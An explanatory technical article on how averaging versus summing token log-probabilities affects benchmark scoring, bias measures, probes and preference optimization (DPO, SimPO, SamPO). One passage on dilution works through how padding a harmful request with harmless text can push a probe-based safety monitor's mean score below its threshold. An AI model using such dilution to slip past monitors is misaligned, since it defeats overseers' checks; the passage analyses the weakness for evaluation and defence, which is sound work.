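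The mix of sources also hid the effect of position. Longer solutions had higher mean log-probabilities, as expected given that later tokens tend to be easier to predict. But the selected solutions were shorter, averaging about 9,800 tokens compared with about 15,400 for the rejected ones. From those two averages alone, a researcher would conclude that the mean favours short texts.

### Words split into pieces

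The same thing happens inside words. The first piece of a split word narrows down what can follow, so the later pieces are easier to predict and raise the mean. *ByteSpan* (2025), which builds tokenizers from a model's predictions of individual bytes, notes that surprisal (the negative log-probability) tends to fall towards the end of a word.

This is why averaging made the models of Michaelov and Arnett fail every agreement item with a plural subject. Let p be the probability of the one-token plural, such as *admire*, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two pieces of the singular, *admires*. The mean log-probability favours the singular when √(p₁p₂) > p, or equivalently when

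p₁p₂ > p².

The left side is the probability of the whole singular verb. If the plural has a probability of 0.01, the singular scores higher whenever its probability exceeds 0.0001. To pass an item with a plural subject, the model would therefore have to assign the correct form more than 100 times the probability of the wrong one. The required ratio is 1/p, so it is higher for less likely verbs, and few specific verbs are likely after an opening such as "The athletes".

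The models' training data contained *admire* about nine times as often as *admires*, and even a nine-to-one preference for *admire* would fail the test. If half the subjects are singular and half are plural, a model that always prefers the singular verb gets 50%, the same as guessing. Someone who saw only that percentage might conclude that the model had learned nothing about agreement, when the summed scores show that it had.

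### Tokens, characters or bytes

Dividing by characters or bytes reduces this problem, because a word's length in those units doesn't depend on how it is split into tokens. In the earlier invented example, the correct form, *admire*, had a log-probability of −4 and *admires* had one of −5.5, but *admires* scored higher per token. Per byte, the scores are −0.67 and −0.79, so *admire* scores higher.

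Scoring per byte also allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers. In an example from *SimCT* (2026), one model splits *happy* into *hap* and *py*, and another splits it into *ha*, *pp* and *y*. If both give the word a log-probability of −3, their scores per token are −1.5 and −1.0, which makes the second model look better. Dividing by the word's five bytes instead gives both models a score of −0.6.

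*TokEval* (2026) describes two problems that can still distort the comparison. Some tokenizers alter unusual characters, so encoding and decoding a text may change its number of bytes, and the evaluator should count the bytes of the original. If a document is too long for the model's context window, the evaluator should count only the part that the model scored. Dividing the score for half a document by the bytes of the whole document would make the model seem to predict the text about twice as well as it did.

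Dividing a score by characters or by bytes gives the same result for plain English, but not for every language. In UTF-8, the usual way to store text, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three. Dividing by bytes therefore shrinks the scores of Chinese text three times as much as dividing by characters, which matters when an evaluator compares answers in different languages.

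Dividing by characters or bytes instead of tokens does not remove the effect of filler, because filler adds to all three. If the four-token answer from the first example has 20 bytes and the six filler tokens have 30, adding the filler still raises the score per byte from −0.20 to −0.09.

The evidence on which divisor works best is mixed. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) often, but not always, got better results on two multiple-choice benchmarks when dividing by characters rather than tokens. *SimCT* tested the choice in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's predictions. Dividing by tokens for words that the two models split differently led to an average benchmark score of 32.8, compared with 32.2 for bytes and 32.0 for no division. These differences are small and come from one pair of models, but they are a reason not to assume that bytes are always better just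 because byte counts don't depend on the tokenizer.

### A few informative tokens among many

Filler, step openings and word pieces all affect the mean in the same way, by changing the share of tokens that have unusual scores. If k of a text's n tokens are informative and average a, and the remaining background tokens average b, the mean is

b + (k/n)(a − b).

As n grows and k stays the same, the mean approaches b. This is dilution.

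Suppose a probe gives +4 to tokens that reveal a harmful request and −2 to all others, and a monitor flags any text whose mean score is above zero. If k of the text's n tokens are informative, the mean is −2 + 6k/n, so the monitor flags the text only when more than a third of its tokens are informative. It would miss a request with 50 informative tokens in any text of 150 tokens or more, so a user could hide the request by pasting in two pages of harmless material. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* found that averaging a probe's scores over all tokens gave a lower AUROC than averaging over the response alone, and dilution may be part of the reason.

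Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. To catch texts in which one token in 100 is informative, the threshold would have to be below −1.94, just 0.06 above the background. Random variation then becomes a problem. Suppose the token scores are independent with a standard deviation of 3, and ten tokens are informative. Those ten raise the mean by two of its standard deviations in a 100-token text, but by only a fifth of one in a 10,000-token text, where no threshold can reliably separate harmful from harmless texts.

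Dilution matters for log-probabilities too if most tokens are easy to predict. *Back to Basics* (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research for the claim that about 20% of positions strongly influence the reasoning that follows. At the other positions, the model often gives its top choice a probability above 0.9. The paper therefore measures confidence by averaging over only the roughly 20% of tokens where the model is least certain.

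Suppose two 100-token solutions each have 80 easy tokens that score −0.02 and 20 hard tokens that average −1.0 in one solution and −1.5 in the other. The means over all tokens are −0.22 and −0.32, a difference of 0.1. The means over the hard tokens alone differ by 0.5.

Filler can still raise the score under this rule, because the number of tokens it selects grows with the text. If the second solution gains 100 easy tokens, the hardest 20% becomes 40 tokens, half of them easy, and the average rises from −1.5 to −0.76. Always taking the 20 hardest tokens would prevent this, but longer texts would then tend to score lower, as they do under the minimum.

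Li and colleagues use their measure in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several solutions to a problem and training makes the correct ones more likely. They reinforce correct solutions more strongly when the model assigns them low confidence, so that it doesn't settle on a single approach. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.6% to 43.3%.

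Their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, show that the size and formula of the adjustment both matter. Accuracy was highest at a weight of 0.3 and fell to 39.0% at a weight of 1. It was 38.5% when the adjustment used only the model's confidence in its answer, and not its confidence in the prompt. But none of the ablations compares the 20% average with an average over all tokens, so the restriction may have contributed little or nothing to the gain.

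Uncertain positions are not always the most useful, either. In one experiment, *SimCT* trained a student on only half of the text units that the student and teacher had split differently. The half where the teacher was most uncertain recovered 76% of the benefit of using all of them, compared with 74% for the least uncertain half and 75% for a random half. The half where the models' shared vocabulary covered the least of the teacher's predictions recovered 88%.

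*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* describes another approach, TokenSAR, which bases each token's weight on how much the meaning of the text changes without it. Bakman and colleagues divide half of the total weight equally among all tokens and the other half according to importance. Suppose that each word of "Mars is known as the Red Planet" is one token and that *Mars* has all the importance. *Mars* then gets 57% of the weight, compared with 14% in an ordinary mean. Its weight stays above 50% however much filler follows, as long as the method recognises the filler as unimportant.

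## Likelihood-based evaluations of knowledge, truthfulness and stereotypes

Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, but a base model, which has learned only to continue text, often can't handle a list of lettered options. Evaluators can instead use the *cloze format*. They append each option to the question separately, score the option's tokens and combine those scores into a sequence score. The option with the highest sequence score counts as the model's answer. Because the model doesn't write an answer itself, the result depends on the aggregation rule as well as on the token scores.

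### Scoring rules for answer options

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating base models, compare four scoring rules. The raw score is the option's summed log-probability after the question, log P(a | q). Two other rules divide this sum by the number of tokens or characters in the option. (Some evaluators divide by bytes instead.) The remaining rule is the *mutual-information correction*, which subtracts the option's score without the question:

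log P(a | q) − log P(a | u),

where u is a neutral prompt such as "Answer:".

Gu and colleagues mention "whirlpool bath" as an option that models are less likely to write than "bathtub". Suppose the question is where to soak sore muscles, and a model gives these two options the invented scores below. The character counts include the space before each option, as in OLMES.

| | "bathtub" | "whirlpool bath" |
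|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 | 3 |
| Characters | 8 | 15 |
| Raw score | **−2.6** | −4.2 |
| Score per token | **−1.30** | −1.40 |
| Score per character | −0.325 | **−0.280** |
| Log-probability after "Answer:" alone | −7.0 | −11.0 |
| Mutual-information score | 4.4 | **6.8** |

The raw score suits a test of what the model would say, but it penalizes correct answers with unusual wording. Dividing by the number of tokens or characters makes sense if length is irrelevant to correctness and the extra tokens in longer answers score about the same as the others, which they often don't. The mutual-information correction makes sense if an option's score without the question reflects only its length and wording. But when a false option is implausible even without the question, its low score partly reflects the model's knowledge, and the correction removes that part too.

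Dividing by length can move the model's choice only to a longer option. Raw scores are negative, so an option can overtake the one with the best raw score only if its score is divided by a larger number. Normalization therefore can't raise accuracy on questions where the right answer is the shortest option, or lower it where the right answer is the longest. By the same reasoning, the mutual-information correction can move choices only to options that are less likely without the question, which are often longer too.

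### Results on knowledge benchmarks

A good scoring rule should at least give stable measurements. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 26 base models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. They evaluated 11 checkpoints of each model, using 80 tasks in total. No one knows the true ability of a partly trained model, so they looked for three signs of a reliable measurement: scores rise as training proceeds (monotonicity), the best model finishes well above chance relative to the noise (non-randomness), and successive checkpoints rank the models in a similar order (ranking consistency).

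Qian and colleagues compared pairs of evaluation setups that differed only in normalization. Dividing the score by the number of characters won 55% of its comparisons, where 50% would mean no advantage. The best rule depended on the criterion. Dividing by characters did best on monotonicity (64%), the mutual-information correction on non-randomness (66%) and the raw score on ranking consistency (57%). The mutual-information correction won only 18% of its comparisons on monotonicity, and its win rate on non-randomness fell to 17% in three larger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Dividing by characters remained the best choice overall in those models.

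These win rates don't reflect the size of each difference. On a scale from 0 to 1 that ranks all the setups by the three criteria together, those that divided by the number of characters averaged 0.59 for the small models, compared with 0.41 for each of the other two rules. This advantage is clearer, but it concerns reliability, and a score that rises steadily during training can still measure the wrong thing.

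Qian and colleagues also found two setups that ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, with 12 of the 15 pairs of models swapping places (a rank correlation of −0.6). One setup used raw scores, and the other divided each score by the number of characters in the response. But the setups also differed in the question format, the accuracy measure, and how they rescaled and averaged the task scores, so the reversal doesn't isolate the effect of normalization.

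Gu and colleagues had earlier compared the accuracy of scoring rules on ten benchmarks, using 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, dividing the score by the number of characters was the most accurate rule for all 15 models. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the mutual-information correction was the most accurate for all 15. OLMES recommends that correction for three benchmarks whose options often contain unusual phrases, dividing by characters for five others, and the raw score for the remaining two. On each benchmark, the models' average accuracy was at most 1.1 percentage points lower with the recommended rule than with the best rule for each model.

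One of the two benchmarks with raw scores is BoolQ, where the only options are "yes" and "no". Each is a single token, so there is no difference in token count to correct. Dividing by characters still gave some models slightly higher accuracy, which Gu and colleagues call an accidental effect of "yes" having one more character than "no". With the leading space, the divisors are 4 and 3, so "yes" wins whenever

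P(yes) > P(no)^(4/3).

If "yes" and "no" share all the probability, "yes" needs only about 45% to win. If the model assigns most of the probability to other text and 1% to "no", "yes" wins with just 0.22%. The advantage for "yes" is therefore largest in models that assign little probability to either word.

#### Why HellaSwag is so sensitive

*Punching Above Their Weight* reports results for the raw sum and the two length-normalized scores. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3 models that the researchers fine-tuned on correct answers from each benchmark. PIQA tests whether a model can pick which of two methods achieves an everyday goal.

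| Model size | HellaSwag, sum | Per token | Per character | PIQA, sum | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 40.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 72.0% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| 1.7B | 50.1% | 64.7% | 66.8% | 76.8% | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| 4B | 57.5% | 73.3% | 75.5% | 79.0% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| 8B | 61.7% | 78.1% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 82.3% | 82.1% |

Dividing each option's score by its length in characters raised accuracy by 12 to 19 points on HellaSwag but by no more than one point on PIQA, most likely because option lengths vary much more on HellaSwag. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2026) reports an average relative length difference of 0.43 for HellaSwag and 0.08 for PIQA.

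Normalization can also lower accuracy on the same benchmark. *Punching Above Their Weight* fine-tuned the 8B model to answer HellaSwag questions with a letter and scored it in that prompt format. Accuracy was 95.3% with summed token scores and 88.4% when the sum was divided by the number of characters. That prompt lists the options, so the first few tokens may establish which option the model is choosing, and the rest are then easy to predict because the model can copy them. The sum would then mostly reflect which option the model selected, and dividing by length would give long options an irrelevant advantage.

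HellaSwag scores still depend on the length of the answer options after being divided by it. Chizhov and colleagues found that the summed score fell as options got longer, while the scores per token and per byte rose, as expected if later tokens are easier to predict. With per-token scores, Llama 3.2 1B answered 72% of questions correctly when the right answer was the longest option and 59% when it wasn't. Length may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of questions could differ in other ways. The right answer is the longest option on 23% of questions and the shortest on another 23%, so a preference for long options makes some questions easier and others harder. It may therefore have little effect on the overall score.

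A more serious problem is that models often don't need the question. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the question, an average of 68% of predictions stayed the same, and all ten models they tested answered 18% of the questions correctly. An early GPT model wrote the wrong options, and many of these options contain errors or nonsense that make them improbable in any context.

The mutual-information correction should reduce this problem, because it subtracts the score an option gets without the question. Yet it wasn't the most accurate rule on HellaSwag for any of the 15 models in the OLMES comparison, probably because it removes the advantage models gain from badly written wrong options. If so, accuracy falls because the test comes closer to measuring what it should, and choosing the most accurate rule would be a mistake.

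#### Cases where normalization lowers accuracy

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared small models trained only on English or only on Spanish, using ARC-Easy's school science questions. The raw score gave the highest accuracy in both languages.

| Scoring rule | English | Spanish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 71.6% | 66.3% | 5.3 |
| Per character | 66.6% | 60.7% | 5.9 |
| Per token | 65.7% | 57.7% | 8.0 |
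| Mutual information | 61.2% | 56.9% | 4.4 |

In the OLMES comparison, dividing by character count had been the most accurate rule on ARC-Easy for 13 of the 15 models. The best rule therefore depends on more than the benchmark, so a recommendation based on one set of models may not suit another. The rule also changes the English model's apparent advantage, which is nearly twice as large per token as under the mutual-information correction. When the models had to write their answers, the gap disappeared, but accuracy in both languages fell to about 33%.

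*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested two of these corrections, length normalization and the mutual-information correction, on models that process both images and text. Both helped when the right answer was shorter and hurt when it was longer, and the average gains were small or negative. Dividing a raw sum of token scores by length should have the opposite effect, since it can only favour longer options, so the uncorrected choices in that experiment may have come from some other score.

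### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its multiple-choice scores, MC1 and MC2, are still in use. *No One Size Fits All* (2026), for example, relies mainly on MC1 to test a method for reducing false statements by language models. *LoFiT* (2024) explains both calculations. For MC1, each question has four or five options, only one of them true, and the model gets a point if the true option has the highest log-probability. For MC2, a question can have several true answers. The evaluator converts each log-probability back into a probability, then divides the total probability of the true answers by the total probability of all the answers.

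Neither calculation corrects for length, so short false answers can score higher than longer true ones. Suppose a model is asked what happens to people who often crack their knuckles, and it scores two answers as follows.

| Answer | Tokens | Mean score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It gives you arthritis" (false) | 5 | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| "It probably does no lasting harm, though some people find the sound unpleasant" (true) | 14 | −0.9 | −12.6 |

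The true answer has more predictable tokens, but the model is about 160 times more likely to write the false one. The model therefore scores 0 on MC1 and 0.006 on MC2. Adding two more true answers, each as likely as the first, would raise MC2 to only 0.018. But adding the short true answer "Nothing", with a log-probability of −4, would raise it to 0.97. MC2 can therefore depend heavily on whether the benchmark happens to include a short true answer.

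The length difference can also distort comparisons between models. If a second model gives every token in both original answers a log-probability 0.6 higher, the false answer scores −4.5 and the true one −4.2. The second model passes MC1, although it differs from the first only in predicting all the tokens better. A developer could mistake a general improvement in language modelling for an improvement in truthfulness.

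This effect on TruthfulQA is predicted from the scoring rule, not measured. Its size depends on how often true answers are longer than false ones, and it would reverse if false answers were longer. A proper test would score the same models under several rules and count the questions whose result changes.

Switching to the mean wouldn't be a good solution for MC2. In the original example, MC2 with per-token scores would be 0.65. Per-token scores usually differ so little that every answer would get a similar weight, so MC2 would stay close to the share of answers that are true, whatever the model had learned. Raw probabilities are also the right measure for predicting which of these statements a model would make.

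*Kalahi* (2024), which uses the same formulas to test whether models give culturally appropriate answers for Filipino users, points out another weakness of MC1. A model gets full credit whether the best answer wins by a wide margin or a tiny one. When the margin is small, a modest difference in length can decide the result.

### CrowS-Pairs and WarBias

CrowS-Pairs tests for social bias with pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotypical sentence, and the ideal is 50%. *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) illustrates the original scoring method with the sentences "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". The method scores each sentence by adding up the log-probabilities of only the words that both sentences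 share. It was designed for models that predict a missing word from the text on both sides, so the evaluator hides each shared word in turn and has the model predict it.

*COBIAS* (2024) criticizes CrowS-Pairs because its sentences vary in length and its scores aren't normalized. This objection has little force against the original bias score, because both sums in a pair contain scores for the same words, and dividing them by the number of shared tokens can't change which sentence scores higher. The objection matters more if researchers average the score differences across pairs, because longer sentences can contribute larger differences.

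It also matters for newer versions that add up every token's score, as *MASCRDM* (2026) does. Suppose a model splits the less common name into three tokens and gives the football sentences the following scores.

| Part of the sentence | John | Shaniqua |
|---|---|---|
| Five shared words | −20 | **−19** |
| Name and pronoun | −6 (2 tokens) | −13 (4 tokens) |
| Sum of all tokens | **−26** | −32 |
| Mean of all tokens | −3.71 | **−3.56** |

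The original method favours the sentence about Shaniqua because the shared words are more likely in that context. Summing the scores of all tokens favours the other sentence, mainly because the name is rare. Averaging them favours the Shaniqua sentence again, partly because the later pieces of a split name tend to be easy to predict. As with TruthfulQA, these reversals are predicted from the arithmetic, and it has not been measured how often they occur on the real benchmark.

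Scoring only the words that differ can inflate the score of a name with several tokens. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) scored CrowS-Pairs this way, hiding one differing token at a time and averaging the results. The name's other tokens stay in the model's input while it predicts the hidden one, which raises the average. *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about groups in the Indian state of Goa, reduces this inflation by also hiding any later tokens of the same word.

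Other problems with CrowS-Pairs come from its sentences, so changing the scoring rule cannot fix them. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) cites an earlier review that found only 3% of the samples admissible.

#### Longer counter-stereotypes

*WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) provides direct evidence that the aggregation rule can reverse a bias measurement. Its benchmark covers stereotypes about veterans and people displaced within Ukraine, and contains 1,007 sets of three sentences in both Ukrainian and English. Each set has a stereotype, a counter-stereotype and an unrelated sentence about the same group. The counter-stereotype is longer than the stereotype in 84% of the sets. It typically attributes an outcome to individual circumstances instead of group membership, which tends to take more words. Summing the token scores favours the stereotypes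 and averaging them favours the counter-stereotypes, so a researcher could conclude from the same token scores that a model is biased against these groups or in their favour.

Makovska and colleagues correct for this with a neutral control. A control estimates the preference that length and wording would produce without the stereotype, so that the evaluator can subtract it. One way to build one is to replace the group with a neutral term. Suppose a stereotype about veterans scores −30 and its counter-stereotype −38, a difference of 8. If the same two sentences about "people" score −33 and −40, a difference of 7, then only 1 of the 8 points is specific to veterans.

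This subtraction resembles the mutual-information correction, but its neutral version keeps the full sentence and changes only the group. The effects of length and wording cancel to the extent that they are equal in both comparisons. They won't cancel completely if the neutral term makes one sentence sound odd, so the choice of neutral term also needs checking.

In the main WarBias results, four of six models preferred stereotypical sentences in Ukrainian about at least one of the two groups, and the preference was strongest in sentences about displaced people. The English scores were mostly balanced.

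### Minimal pairs and single-letter answers

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by comparing texts of the same length. In a *minimal pair*, two sentences differ only in the detail under test. Each WinoGrande question, for example, has a blank and two candidate names. The evaluator inserts each name and scores the words after it, which are the same in both cases. Gu and colleagues point out that normalization then makes no difference.

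Minimal pairs can still give contradictory results. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) measured whether Llama-3.1-8B associated mathematical ability more with boys or girls. "Good at math" had a higher mean log-probability after "Girls" (−2.82) than after "Boys" (−3.15), which seems to favour girls. But "bad at math" also scored higher after "Girls" (−2.78) than after "Boys" (−3.26), so the model also seemed to associate girls more with being bad at it. Across several models and four languages, 17–30% of the stereotypes they tested produced such contradictions.

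Their solution is to subtract one comparison from the other. The differences between boys and girls are −0.33 for "good" and −0.48 for "bad", so the combined score is

−0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15,

which means that the model associates boys with being good at math, relative to being bad at it, slightly more than it does girls.

Length again affects this combined score if the two attributes have different numbers of tokens. Suppose the positive attribute had six tokens and the negative one four, with the same means. The summed differences would be −1.98 and −1.92, and the combined score would be −0.06 instead of 0.15. Real attributes differ in length, as in the example "chatter constantly" and "are quiet and reserved". Minimal pairs also limit what a benchmark can test. Stepanova and colleagues started with 304 stereotypes but could use only 194 in English, because the others didn't fit a fixed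 order of group and attribute or had wording that depended on the group.

Another approach is to list the options in the prompt and compare the probabilities of their letters. Each letter is normally one token, so the sum and the mean of its token scores are identical. This format also allows an option such as "none of the above", which makes little sense when the alternatives aren't in the prompt. WarBias uses listed options for its 240 multiple-choice questions per language. The right answer is "not enough information" if the text doesn't identify who did something.

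The main drawback is that the test now also measures whether the model can use the format. Biderman and colleagues compared the two formats on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Cloze format | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
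| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

When answering with letters, the first two models do little better than guessing, although their cloze scores show that they have some relevant knowledge. For the last two, the cloze format greatly understates what they can do. Gu and colleagues saw the same change within one training run. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, OLMo-7B-0424 scored at chance with letters until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, but its cloze score was informative before then.

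OLMES therefore runs both formats and keeps the better result for each model. This avoids penalizing weak models for being unable to use the letter format or strong ones for the limits of cloze scoring. But a table of results can then compare one model's cloze score with another's letter score. Scoring letters also doesn't remove every tokenization problem. *Punching Above Their Weight* cites earlier research in which accuracy changed by up to 11% depending on whether the space after "Answer:" was part of the same token as the letter.

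For truthfulness and stereotypes, the letter and cloze formats also measure different behaviour. A model that picks the true statement from a list may still write the misconception when it answers freely. Letter probabilities can't detect that, but raw cloze scores at least measure how likely the model is to write each statement. Biderman and colleagues note, however, that many commercial models are available only through interfaces that don't reveal log-probabilities, so outside researchers have to judge the text that the models write.

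## Preference optimization: summed and averaged implicit rewards

Likelihood scores can also be used to train a model. In preference optimization, people or another model compare two responses to a prompt and mark one as better. Training adjusts the language model to give the better response a higher score. The aggregation rule is part of that score, so it affects what the model learns to write.

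### From a preference pair to a loss

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation of direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the goal of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback: find a model π that earns a high reward r(x, y) for its response y to a prompt x, but stays close to a reference model π_ref. Formally, π should maximize the expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference. The solution is

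π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Any trained model therefore defines a reward, its implicit reward. The Bradley–Terry model says that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the sigmoid. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. DPO fits the model to the recorded preferences by minimizing

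−log σ(β(S₁ − S₂)),

where S₁ and S₂ are the log-ratios of the whole preferred response and the whole rejected response, and therefore sums over their tokens. The derivation never mentions length, but a longer response adds more terms to its sum.

Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.02, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of 0.04. DPO uses the sums, which are 6 and 4, so the pair is ranked correctly. Averaging reverses the ranking because training has raised the log-probability of the rejected response twice as much per token.

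The rule also changes how hard training pushes on each token. Under DPO, the push on the log-probability of every token has the same size,

β · σ(−β(S₁ − S₂)),

upwards in the preferred response and downwards in the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the second factor is 0.45 here, and each token gets a push of 0.045. The preferred response gets 13.5 in total and the rejected one 4.5. If the loss uses means, each push is divided by the length of the response. With β = 5, the total is about 2.6 for each response, but each token of the short, rejected response gets three times the push of a token in the long one.

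### Does DPO favour long answers?

The literature conflicts on length bias in DPO, sometimes within one paper. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) point out that long responses dominate DPO's training because their tokens are not down-weighted, but they also suggest that dividing by the reference model's probability counteracts length bias.

Much of the conflict comes from scoring different texts. As noted earlier, the implicit reward tends to rise with length on the trained model's own samples, but it can fall with length on the training pairs. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) observes that DPO tends to lower the likelihood of both responses in a pair. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens with an average implicit reward of −0.02, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −0.1. The sums are −6 and −10, so the preferred response correctly ranks higher. With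 600 tokens and the same average, it would score −12 and rank below the rejected one.

Whether DPO makes a model write longer answers depends on the data. Raising a token's probability lowers the probability of every other token at that position, including the one that ends the response. Each token before the end of a preferred response therefore pushes the model slightly towards continuing, while each one in a rejected response pushes it slightly towards stopping. Under a sum, the longer response contributes more of these pushes, so training should lengthen the model's answers if the preferred responses are mostly longer than the rejected ones, and shorten them if they are mostly shorter.

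How much DPO lengthens answers also depends on the starting model. Lu and colleagues used DPO to train two models on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which preferred responses tend to be longer. Tulu2-13B-SFT's answers grew from 262 tokens to 372, but Llama3-8B-Instruct's stayed at about 420. Meta had already trained the Llama model on preferences, which may be why its answers did not get longer.

Lu and colleagues also trained the Tulu model on two subsets of 27,000 pairs, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks, next to the results of their method, SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens. The model scored 49.7 before this training.

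| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When the preferred responses were shorter, DPO lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 37.2 to 6.0, compared with 33.9 under SamPO. A likely cause is that the rejected responses had more tokens, so most of the training went into making text less probable. SamPO removes that imbalance by comparing equal numbers of tokens. Lu and colleagues give a less likely explanation, that DPO underestimates the reward in such pairs and so learns less from them. An underestimated margin makes the factor σ(−β(S₁ − S₂)) larger, which strengthens the update, and learning too little would have left the model near its starting score.

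### A length penalty and equal samples

Park and colleagues proposed a direct correction in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If the preferred response has n₁ tokens and the rejected one n₂, the loss becomes

−log σ(β(S₁ − S₂) + α(n₁ − n₂)).

The added term discourages length, even though it looks like a bonus for it. It comes from subtracting α per token from the reward in the original objective and repeating the derivation. When the preferred response is longer, the term already accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns less from the pair. In the example above, α = 0.01 adds 2 to the margin and cuts the pair's weight from 0.45 to 0.10. If the preferred response had been 200 tokens shorter than the rejected one, with the same sums, the weight would have risen to 0.86.

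The strength, α, has to be chosen carefully. Even at 0.05, the lowest value Meng and colleagues tried, a length difference of 200 tokens adds 10 to the margin, so the pair has almost no effect on training.

They compared the penalty with plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. The penalty changed this rate by between −0.6 and +2.3 points across four starting models. Responses were about 10% shorter in the case with the largest gain. Lu and colleagues found a loss of 1.6 points for the Tulu model and a gain of 4.2 for the Llama model. The penalty controls length, but the evidence that it improves answers is mixed.

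SamPO, the method from the table, keeps the sum but draws the same number of tokens at random from each response, as many as the shorter one has. If the average log-ratios are m₁ and m₂, the expected margin is

min(n₁, n₂) · (m₁ − m₂).

In the example this is 100 × (0.02 − 0.04) = −2, compared with +2 under DPO. On average, SamPO ranks a pair as the mean does, but the size of the margin still grows with the length of the shorter response. Lu and colleagues also tried multiplying the difference between the two means by the pair's average length, which gives −4 in the example.

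| Tulu2-13B trained with | Benchmark average | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.8 | 15.0% | 372 |
| Length penalty | 52.6 | 13.4% | 250 |
| Rescaled mean | 52.4 | 14.5% | 283 |
| SamPO | 53.0 | 17.6% | 339 |

Lu and colleagues attribute SamPO's advantage over the mean to the variation between tokens, which averaging removes. This explanation is hard to assess because the two versions also scale their margins differently, one by the shorter length and the other by the average length. A fair test would give both the same scale. SamPO also doesn't always shorten answers. When Lu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, to summarize online posts, SamPO's summaries averaged 70 tokens and DPO's averaged 54.

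### SimPO: averaging without a reference model

SimPO (2024) drops the reference model and uses the mean log-probability as the reward. With ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the mean log-probabilities of the two responses, its loss is

−log σ(βℓ₁ − βℓ₂ − γ).

The constant γ is a target margin by which the preferred response's score has to exceed the other's. Because a mean is much smaller than a sum, β has to be larger. Meng and colleagues used values of 2 to 2.5 for SimPO and searched between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO.

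Their ablation removed one part at a time. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two versions of Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned one version on conversations themselves, and Mistral-7B's developer had already trained the other to follow instructions.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without target margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
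| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Without length normalization, SimPO did worse than DPO and the models wrote long, repetitive text. A sum of log-probabilities favours short texts, but training on it can have the opposite effect, because only pairs with long preferred responses have much influence. Suppose every token starts at a log-probability of −1. A preferred response of 300 tokens scores −300 against −100 for a rejected one of 100 tokens, so the loss is large and training strongly raises the probability of the long text. If the short response is preferred, its score is already 200 higher and the model learns almost nothing from the pair.

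Measurements by Meng and colleagues fit this account. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and mean log-probability was 0.82 for the model trained without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The SimPO value was close to the one before preference training. Mean log-probability multiplied by β is the reward only for SimPO, so the 0.59 does not measure how DPO's implicit reward depends on length.

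The ablation shows that a sum of log-probabilities is a bad reward. It doesn't show that DPO's sum of log-ratios is bad too, since that sum starts at zero for every response and so favors neither response in a pair at first. SimPO's lead over DPO doesn't show this either, because the two methods differ in three ways. Setting γ to zero removed nearly three quarters of SimPO's lead on Mistral-Base.

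Meng and colleagues also argue that the mean is the better reward because it matches the quantity used to guide generation. This is true when a search ranks candidates by mean log-probability, but their own tests sampled answers token by token or took the most probable token at each step, and neither method compares means. SimPO's practical results are a stronger argument for it.

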